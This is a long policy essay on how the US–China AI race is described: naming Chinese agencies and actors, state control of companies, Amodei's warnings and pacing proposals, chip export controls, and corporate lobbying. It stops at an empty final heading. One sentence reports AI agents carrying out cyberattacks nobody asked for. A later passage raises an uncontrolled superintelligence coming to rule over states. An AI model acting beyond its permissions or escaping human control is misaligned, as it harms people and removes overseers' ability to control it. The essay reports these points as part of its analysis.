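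DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* reports that the four people who translated China's 2017 national AI plan for DigiChina came away with three different views of its significance. One saw a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Another saw a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the officials who wrote it. If those officials were partly trying to win influence or money for their own departments, the plan is weaker evidence of a single national purpose than the English-language debate often assumes.

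Translators can also disagree about individual words, including the Chinese term for AGI. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's message about AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, let contributors use their own translations, and Webster footnoted substantial differences. A journalist who quotes one translation can at least say whose it is.

Specialists also name the office responsible. In its history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, identifies the Ministry of Science and Technology as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps the system as it stood in 2026, for the benefit of American officials preparing for talks:

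- The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI, and runs mandatory registration and testing of models before release.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, an economic planning body, coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises China's leaders on long-term scientific questions and funds major projects.
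- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the rules.

Naming the actor affects what a claim means. For most of the past five years, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, concentrated on the political risks of AI-generated content. Only more recently did it turn to dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. "China tests its AI models" is true, but an American safety researcher could easily misunderstand it. "China's internet regulator requires tests before release, and long focused them on political content" makes the purpose of the tests much clearer.

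A country's name works as shorthand for a broad pattern of activity, but a claim about intent needs to name people who can hold that intent. Samm Sacks, quoted in Transformer, describes China as "a complex and pluralistic society with robust internal debate, competing interests and diverse stakeholders". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified in April 2026 at a House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026) opens by saying that "China is pursuing a full-stack approach to AI development", which means working on everything from chips to applications. In the next sentence, he attributes goals to "Chinese policymakers".

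At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described the methods of Chinese companies and the Chinese Communist Party in "their escalating campaign" against American AI (Mahmood, 2026). He names the actors, but by using the word "their" he also claims that the companies and the party are working together.

### What Putin said in 2017

Quotations need context even when the speaker is a head of state. On 1 September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Writers often quote the line alone, as a sign that Russia has joined a race for domination.

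Just before Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, he called the technology the future of all humankind and said that it brought enormous opportunities as well as threats that are hard to predict. Just afterwards, he said that nobody should have a monopoly, and promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it does with nuclear technology. Readers need not believe him, since he gave up nothing by making the promise and Russia's nuclear exports bring it money and influence. But his remarks as a whole are better evidence that he thought AI was powerful and feared a foreign monopoly than that he had a plan to rule the world. They are also very little evidence of what Russian laboratories were doing.

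### Can the Chinese state direct the companies?

Naming the actor may seem unnecessary if the Chinese state can tell companies what to do. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside many companies. Millwood recalled that the government had once ordered a hundred-billion-dollar industry to shut down, probably a reference to the 2021 crackdown on private tutoring. On this view, a chip in Alibaba's data centre is available to the state whenever officials want it, and "China has the chip" is accurate enough.

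Several American analysts and politicians hold some version of this view. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Staheli (2026) says that the Chinese state's strategy aligns public and private interests in AI, and that its policy "directs or strongly incentivizes" data sharing between companies, universities and government. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, describes state institutions, leading laboratories and companies as "mobilized in concert". At a House hearing on DeepSeek, one lawmaker called the firm "a company directly influenced by the Chinese Communist Party", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

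Sourbut answers that state control is a further claim, which writers should state and support. When Millwood suggested that governments might "step in", Sourbut pointed out that this could mean seizing a company's models for military use, imposing safety rules, or doing nothing until it was too late. He would instead ask how quickly and completely a government could take over the researchers, models and computing power in its territory, and in what circumstances it would want to.

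His answer works well against claims about what has already happened. A law that lets officials demand help does not show that they demanded it in a particular case. Staheli's phrase covers both an order and an incentive, and a company that shares data to earn a subsidy makes a different choice from one that obeys a command. Johnson cites Alibaba's plans for a global network as a sign of how Beijing views AGI. That inference works only if Alibaba's strategy reflects the government's thinking, which itself needs evidence.

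Party control does not guarantee a single plan either. Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the party, but he also describes agencies with overlapping roles and rivalries. He was told that when officials debated creating a Chinese AI safety institute in 2024, parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government eventually settled on an association of existing organisations. The leadership also changed its priorities. It cracked down on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, then put more weight on helping them develop after ChatGPT showed how far ahead the United States was. A description of "China's plan" for its technology companies written in 2021 would have needed revising two years later.

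The case for naming the actor is weaker when the question is what the Chinese government could do in future. A military planner preparing for a war over Taiwan has good reason to count every advanced chip in China, whoever owns it, because the government might requisition them all. One of Sourbut's critics on the EA Forum imagined a history without the Manhattan Project, in which General Electric and other companies slowly worked out how to build nuclear weapons, and argued that the US government would have had to take over at some point. Sourbut found this plausible but not inevitable. If the critic is right about AI, a company's nationality will matter more as its models become more powerful, in the United States as well as in China.

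Secrecy also makes state control hard to document. Sheehan reports that China's leaders never announced the National Development and Reform Commission's role as coordinator of AI policy, and that outsiders cannot tell how well it works. If writers mentioned state control only when they had a document to prove it, they would regularly mistake hidden direction for independence. They can avoid this by separating what a government has the power to do from what the evidence shows it is doing or plans to do. A writer who says "Alibaba ordered the chips, and the Chinese government could probably requisition them, but there is no public evidence that it plans to" gives the planner the information he needs without inventing a decision in Beijing.

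## The case for plain warnings about rival states

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both name the Chinese Communist Party and argue that advanced AI in its hands would endanger people far beyond China. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on AI officially warned about China's progress. People who share these concerns think speakers should state them openly, even when diplomats would rather they did not.

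### Why the type of government matters

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei thinks that if current trends hold for another year or two, a data centre could do the work of a "country of geniuses". Of 100 million such workers, 10 million could plan military strategy, 10 million could work on making drones and 10 million could analyse intelligence. A country three years behind might then be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War US Marines.

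That would be true whichever country led. Amodei cares what type of government leads because of how it might use the power. A drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and a surveillance system could infer intimate details of every citizen's life. A dictator who no longer depended on soldiers and informers would be very hard to remove, so Amodei worries that repression could become permanent. He therefore wants the most powerful countries to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against such uses.

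Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer, he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. But he finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

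In Amodei's analogy, the swordsmen are three years behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is currently six to seven months behind the United States. If China led by that much instead, it would be much less dangerous than a three-year lead, unless AI progress became so fast that six months was enough to open a similar gap. Amodei has some reason to expect this. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

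### Why the public has to hear it

On Amodei's view, warnings have to come before the danger is obvious, because Congress can take several years to act and he expects AI to change enormously in that time. He recalls that it used to be hard to interest policymakers in anything but a hands-off approach, because the AI they could see looked like another consumer app.

He also rejects the idea, popular in his industry, that AI needs better marketing. He writes that people worry because AI's risks are real, and that their concern is "democratic accountability working as it should". He was writing about AI in general, but the same reasoning applies to warnings about foreign governments. Voters pay for drones through their taxes and for export controls through lost sales, and they cannot judge whether either is worth the cost unless someone describes the threat.

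The 2021 commission is the best example of an early warning that led to action. It judged that the United States was not sufficiently prepared, and the Biden administration imposed broad chip controls the following year. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on those controls to several people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. But this history is a better argument for warning officials than for warning the public, because a small group of specialists shaped the policy and public opinion plays no part in Transformer's account.

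### Why chip controls need a stated reason

Export controls cost American companies sales, so supporters of the controls should explain to those companies why they are needed. The right policy also depends on that explanation. Transformer describes how Biden officials restricted chip exports because they came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near, which weakened the case for the restrictions. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to build its own chips.

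Officials have no good answer to Sacks if they privately believe that AI will decide the balance of power but politely call chip controls a trade measure. Amodei says openly that he thinks AI will reshape geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and that treating it as an instrument of trade policy misses this. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his September request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic warned that it would be "no solace" if an authoritarian triumph happened "on the back of American compute" (computing power).

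Stating the reason also lets critics test it in a way they can't test a vague reference to "national interests". If a government says it is blocking a chip because of its military value, an engineer can ask whether armies need that chip.

### How euphemism misleads

Supporters of plain warnings regard euphemism as a kind of inaccuracy. Suppose a researcher concludes that a one-party state could use AI to monitor every citizen, but writes only that "countries have different approaches to AI governance". The sentence is true, but readers will think the problem is less serious than the researcher does.

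Chinese officials use euphemisms too. In September 2026 a top security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) explains that he meant the United States. Without that explanation, a reader could not tell whom he was accusing or check whether he was right.

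The same standard rules out exaggeration, and Amodei has sometimes applied it to claims about China. After DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in early 2025, he wrote an essay about export controls, partly because, as he told the newsletter ChinaTalk, he had seen many incorrect claims from people who had only just started paying attention. They were amazed by how cheap the model was, but costs had been falling across the industry for some time. He continued to support chip controls while telling people that R1 was less of a break with the past than they thought.

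### Norms for plain speakers

On this view, speakers should warn of threats early, because passing laws and building factories take years. They should also say how confident they are, so that they don't present a guess as a finding.

Another norm is not to soften findings for diplomatic comfort. Amodei published his September essay twelve days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered that "fearmongering" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The two presidents still agreed to an official AI dialogue later that month. This shows that one forceful warning need not stop talks, but it is weak evidence that such warnings are harmless, because Amodei does not speak for the American government.

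Falcucci makes the best point against this norm in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but asks how much emphasis on the threat is useful. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose. A supporter of plain warnings can add this, as long as it does not replace the finding about the threat.

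The last norm is to distinguish a government from its people. Anthropic's policy paper warns against making it easier for "the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) to catch up, and does not accuse Chinese people in general. Amodei is less consistent. His September essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, refers to "CCP-associated projects" that could pull ahead of American ones. That phrase could cover a military laboratory or any large Chinese company, so it doesn't clearly separate the party from the private sector.

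Careful wording may also do little to reassure the people it is meant to spare. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI cheaply to everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Liu was hardly repeating official lines, since the post also expressed worry about getting past the censors. However carefully Americans word their criticism of the party, chip controls still limit what researchers like Liu can do.

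### How Amodei's position on China has changed

Amodei's early proposals relied on pressure. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described an "entente strategy", in which a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to important chips. As Transformer summarises it, authoritarian countries could become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military.

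*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. It also criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, which such a coalition could create even if its members intended only to defend themselves.

Amodei's 2026 essays keep the warning but change the proposal. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which set out to map the risks of AI and plan how to defeat them. In June he summarised part of it as a warning about "ultra-repressive, AI-powered tyranny". He still proposed a coalition of democracies that month, but each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would gradually admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards, such as rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally, he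 wrote, the whole world would join. The essay's discussion of geopolitics names China only once, in a passage about chip controls.

By September Amodei was asking for a slowdown. KNBA quotes him as writing that global pacing, by which he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, "will require cooperation with China", which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement in his essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. His model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself was SALT, the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

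So he describes the danger about as severely as before, but he now wants to make agreements with authoritarian governments as they are, rather than press them to change. Even so, he told CBS News that month that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

The two parts of Amodei's position are hard to combine. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KNBA that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like when the United States is restricting its access to computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would still threaten trade restrictions, but to win a mutual agreement. This is a more coherent version of Amodei's position because China would gain something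 by agreeing.

### Would Chinese leadership be worse than American leadership?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than American leadership, and their answer affects how forcefully they think anyone should warn about China. The best argument that it would be worse is that China has fewer checks on power. American courts, elections and newspapers can expose or stop abuses, though often late. The Chinese Communist Party faces no independent courts or competitive elections. If AI could make a government's power permanent, the world would be safer with a leading country whose citizens could still remove their government.

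Some in the safety community also argue that if Chinese developers think less about how to control superintelligence, they may be more likely to lose control of it. The United States has independent evaluators, published company safety policies and employees who have resigned in protest, and China has fewer of each. But Chinese safety research has grown. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI in the half-year to May 2024. Nor have the American strengths prevented failures. Amodei's September essay describes cyberattacks that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked, and he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

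The best argument on the other side is that if nobody could control the AI, it would matter little whether it came from California or Hangzhou. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with superintelligence might come to rule over other states, but that a superintelligence outside human control could take that position itself.

American leadership also doesn't guarantee democratic control. Amodei himself doubts that it is safe to leave AI entirely to either governments or companies. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk, safeguards that would be unnecessary if American institutions were already strong enough.

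A person can firmly believe that the Chinese Communist Party would be a worse leader than the United States and still oppose racing. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing would cut the chance of permanent Chinese dominance from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 25%. Racing would then make sense only to someone who thought Chinese dominance was more than one and a half times as bad as losing control. The argument about checks on power is a good reason to prefer American leadership, provided that someone can control the technology and that the checks survive.

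### What a bad regime does and does not prove

A government's record of repression is good evidence of how it would use AI that it controlled, but much weaker evidence of what it is building now. A repressive government might want superintelligence for the power it would bring, or might fear a technology that it could not control. The political tests that China's internet regulator requires before a model's release are a small example of how the wish for control can hinder developers.

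Claims about present activity therefore need evidence of that activity. The 2021 commission pointed to China's "plans, resources and progress", which are different kinds of evidence. Plans show what officials want, resources show what they might manage, and only progress shows what they have done. Qian argues that many claims about Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Aschenbrenner predicted that the party would wake up to AGI. That was a claim about a future change of mind, so even a perfect account of the party's past crimes could not confirm it.

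Supporters of plain warnings argue that authoritarian governments are secretive, so by the time outsiders could prove a programme existed, it might be too late to respond. They also note that governments have underestimated rivals before. Because intentions can change in a week while a chip factory takes years to build, they think it prudent to prepare for what a rival could do, whatever it intends now.

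These are good reasons for precautions such as chip controls, but not for saying that the rival has already started. Amodei avoids this mistake in his best-known sentence on the subject by describing what a Chinese lead "would" do. A speaker could go further and give a forceful warning without claiming that there is a secret programme or a race: "We do not know whether China's government is trying to build superintelligence. If it got there first, it could make its repression permanent, so we should not sell it the chips."

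### Can a warning avoid the logic of a race?

Leaving out the word "race" is not always enough. Qian quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them time to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulation. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, for example, Trump rejected calls to slow down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

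According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replied in a follow-up that autumn that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back. ChinaTalk's estimates support him, suggesting that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too, by leaving them less to follow. A speaker who says, for example, that a six-month lead leaves room for a three-month delay turns the warning into an argument for a specific amount of caution.

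What a warning emphasises may also matter. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. Agreement also becomes harder as the winner's advantage grows. Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a Chinese lead in AI that "nothing else would matter", which puts that advantage at its maximum. The model is highly simplified, but if it is roughly right, Amodei's account of the runaway agents would do more to bring China to an agreement than his account of what a winner could do.

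## Who gains from claims of a race with China

Many people who warn that China may win an AI race would benefit from the policies they recommend. Some researchers think this is a large part of why the race narrative has spread. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls talk of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms". Such talk helps them win money and contracts from their own government, and perhaps from other governments that fear falling behind. It also lets them argue that a proposed rule would harm the country, which is more persuasive than saying it would harm their profits. Eventually, the firms may seem too important to national strategy for any government to let them fail.

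On this view, speakers should disclose what they stand to gain when they make claims about China. Listeners should give less weight to claims from people with a stake in them, unless independent evidence supports those claims.

### What companies asked for

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the fullest history of these claims. It traces how technology companies used the race narrative from 2017 onward to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu, a journalist, based much of her article in Transformer on the paper.

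One of the earliest cases is Sam Altman's reported 2017 pitch about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which relays an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Altman made the claim repeatedly. When US intelligence officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Only one official is cited as calling the claim a sales pitch, and that official could have misjudged Altman's motive. But even if Altman believed the rumour, he was using it to ask for public money.

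In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused data from the site. He argued against restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition, because otherwise "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square, which Liu describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government.

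Defence companies wanted more public spending. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, and Scale AI both cited China when they called for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The companies gained from the spending, but this doesn't show that their warnings caused it. Mark Esper, then Defense Secretary, also cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

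Other campaigns aimed to block proposed laws. According to AI Now, opponents used the arms race argument against a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

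OpenAI made the argument most broadly in its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, which mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Chinese developers might well gain an advantage if only American companies had to respect copyright, but that does not settle whether writers should be paid.

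Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the arms race to China. The ban did not become law.

Companies and investors also spend money on elections, largely through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched one called Leading the Future. It raised over $100 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two more, one of them to influence AI policy in California. A company concerned about a state law on AI testing could therefore pay for advertisements there about Chinese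 power.

### The executive order of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. Under the order, companies could have volunteered to give the government early access to their most advanced models, so that officials could look for cybersecurity risks. The draft reportedly set this access at between 14 and 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

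Trump gave competition with China as a reason for postponing the AI executive order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead". Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) notes that he did not say which parts of the text he disliked. It also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the postponement followed a push from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced AI models.

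Trump may have had other reasons for delaying the order. He also worried that it could be a "blocker" while AI was bringing investment and jobs. Exame's *O que explica Trump adiar ordem executiva sobre escrutínio de novas IAs* (2026) reports that four people told Politico the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump might have cited China to reporters even if he delayed the order for the sake of the ceremony.

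Within two weeks Trump signed an order after all. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The maximum review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Industry pressure may have produced that change, and the China argument may have helped, but neither stopped the order.

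### One race and two chip policies

The Biden and Trump administrations both promised to beat China, but they drew opposite conclusions about chip exports. Biden's officials, who feared China might reach AGI first, tightened their 2022 export controls in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts.

The Trump administration at first went further, blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the Biden-era limits. Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars in inventory. In the summer of 2025, the administration let the sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits this reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told Trump that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the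 aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that AI systems run on.

The AI Action Plan turned this idea into a wider policy that July. The administration would promote exports of American AI technology, speed up data centre construction, remove federal rules and discourage state ones. It would also buy more AI, especially for the military. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

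Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wanted to win the race as much as Huang said he did, but they were appalled by the H20 decision. In a letter to Lutnick, they called it "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's military and economic edge in AI.

The claim that America is in a race with China is therefore a poor guide to what America should do. Keeping chips out of Chinese laboratories makes sense if the race is to build AGI first, but if the race is for customers, it makes sense to sell them chips. A speaker who wants to justify a policy has to say what winning means and how the policy would help, and listeners can then check those more specific claims.

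Huang's argument, for example, works only if Chinese companies that can buy American chips stay dependent on them. In the first test of this, Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and within weeks China's internet regulator had banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. But the insult may have caused part of this reaction, so the episode is not a clean test of the policy.

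Companies' positions on chip export controls largely match their business interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to Chinese customers. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so the controls it supports also hold back its rivals. What companies say also depends on the political mood. Phenomenal World reports that when the administration asked for comments in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest selling leading American AI hardware to China. By September, after the H20 reversal, executives were speaking openly about the markets they might lose. New information about China probably doesn't explain such a quick change.

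### Why interested groups exaggerate threats

Rendall and colleagues compare lobbying by the AI industry to older cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. They cite the political scientist Jack Snyder, who asked in *Myths of Empire* (1991) why great powers so often expanded until other countries united against them.

Snyder argues that when a country builds battleships it does not need, shipyards and admirals gain a great deal while each taxpayer loses a little. Shipyards therefore have much more reason to lobby for the ships than taxpayers have to oppose them. The admirals also know more about foreign navies than the public does, so few people can tell when they exaggerate.

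One such group can rarely set national policy alone, so several groups back one another's demands. In Snyder's account of Germany before the First World War, the navy and heavy industry got a fleet that alarmed Britain, while landowners got grain tariffs that angered Russia. Germany ended up with more enemies than any of these groups would have chosen. Politicians who exaggerate threats to sell such policies may come to believe their own exaggerations. The theory therefore does not require anyone to lie, which is consistent with Rendall and colleagues' view that some promoters of the race narrative probably believe it.

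Much of this fits AI. Developers could save large sums if governments dropped testing rules, while everyone else would share the added risk. The Action Plan also looks like a bargain among several groups. Developers get fewer rules, builders get faster permits, defence contractors get more orders and chipmakers get help with exports.

But AI companies' inside knowledge is mostly about their own models. Intelligence agencies are better placed to know what Beijing is planning, which is why officials could check Altman's story and reject it. Companies have a greater advantage over the public than over officials, because people who see a super PAC's advertisement can't check its claims with an intelligence agency.

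Claims of a race can also hurt the companies that benefit from them. AI Now calls the arms race argument "a double-edged sword" for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle, because it helped justify controls that cut them off from customers. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that linking digital technology to national security encourages the government to review and license American AI too. Companies that promote the race narrative to avoid regulation could therefore face more regulation.

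### Is the argument weak enough to need this explanation?

An argument can spread because it is good, so critics who say the case for racing spreads because it serves someone's interests should first show that it is weak. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, tries to do this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure, leaving aside whether "race" is the right word. He argues that it would only if a lead in AI lasted, the rules slowed companies down a lot, and the extra speed added more security than the lost oversight had provided.

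Abiri finds all of these assumptions false. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears that quickly is not worth giving up safety rules for. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. On the third, he warns that deregulation would make it easier for attackers to use AI for disinformation and biological weapons, and harder for anyone to control AGI. He concludes that the argument persists because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want simple stories and the public is ready to see competition everywhere.

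Abiri's argument is strongest against people who claim that a few months without rules would secure a permanent lead. It is weaker against those who think a small lead when AGI arrives would decide everything, because they would see a two per cent gap as a reason to hurry. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a test that delays a model's release may affect a company differently from an emissions limit. Reasonable people could therefore still accept parts of the argument for speed without having a financial interest in it.

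### Interested speakers can be right

Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake when it argued that export controls would encourage China to develop its own chips. The lack of Chinese orders that Treasury Secretary Bessent described in November 2026 fits that prediction. It does not prove Nvidia right, because China's ban on purchases probably contributed. But an official who ignored the prediction because it came from Nvidia would have missed a useful warning.

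Biden's officials also seem to have believed what they said about China. Amadori and colleagues quote a January 2025 Axios article in which reporters recalled background conversations with the president's senior aides. The aides talked about misinformation and job losses, but were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to keep China from winning. Officials who used the claim only as a public slogan would have had less reason to repeat it in private, although these aides knew they were talking to journalists.

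### Safety groups have interests too

Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on catastrophic risks, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's approach. It also helped fund a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic.

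*A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, describes how the policy discussion narrowed. In 2021 and 2022 it was about preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI. It then focused on China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Policymakers came to support helping American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. Safety advocates who had wanted more caution about AGI therefore had reason to worry about a policy some of them had helped to shape.

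People who warn about AI can also make money from it. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion. The Internet Governance Project calls Anthropic's combination of safety aims and support for chip controls incoherent, but people can hold inconsistent views without being selfish.

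Critics of the race narrative also have interests. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Liu works. Hashim, one of her co-authors on *When the Chips are Down*, edits Transformer. Liu discloses all these ties in her article. The foundation has funded organisations that helped build the case for chip controls as well as a publication that criticises the race narrative, so readers cannot infer a recipient's conclusions from its funder.

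### Did the lobbying change decisions?

Much of the historical evidence shows who said what and who later benefited. To show influence, a researcher would also need evidence that officials would have decided differently without the lobbying.

The H20 reversal comes closest to showing that fear of China sways policy, but it shows only that a company can. The administration had blocked sales of the chip to China, and the president changed his mind after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person. According to Phenomenal World, Huang won by arguing that the sales would serve American interests, against the advice of people who were more worried about China.

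The China argument's effect on SB 1047 is less clear. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as Andreessen Horowitz wanted, but his main stated objection was that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The China argument may still have influenced him privately.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses connected lightly regulated AI with American values and described other countries as hostile competitors, and several senators then made the same connection. The senators may have learned this from the witnesses or already believed it.

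A rival explanation is that officials started the race narrative. He and Heeks find that government actors and policy pundits largely drive the "AI cold war" framing, because they see AI as central to national security. The first Trump administration called China's economic rise a military threat in its 2017 National Security Strategy, before most of the lobbying described here. On this account, companies noticed what officials feared and presented their requests accordingly. They would then have exploited the race narrative more than invented it, though they could still have made it stronger.

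Companies may not always need the China argument to get light regulation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, used to work for Scale AI, and the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Officials with such backgrounds might favour light regulation even if China had no AI industry.

### How to disclose and how much to discount

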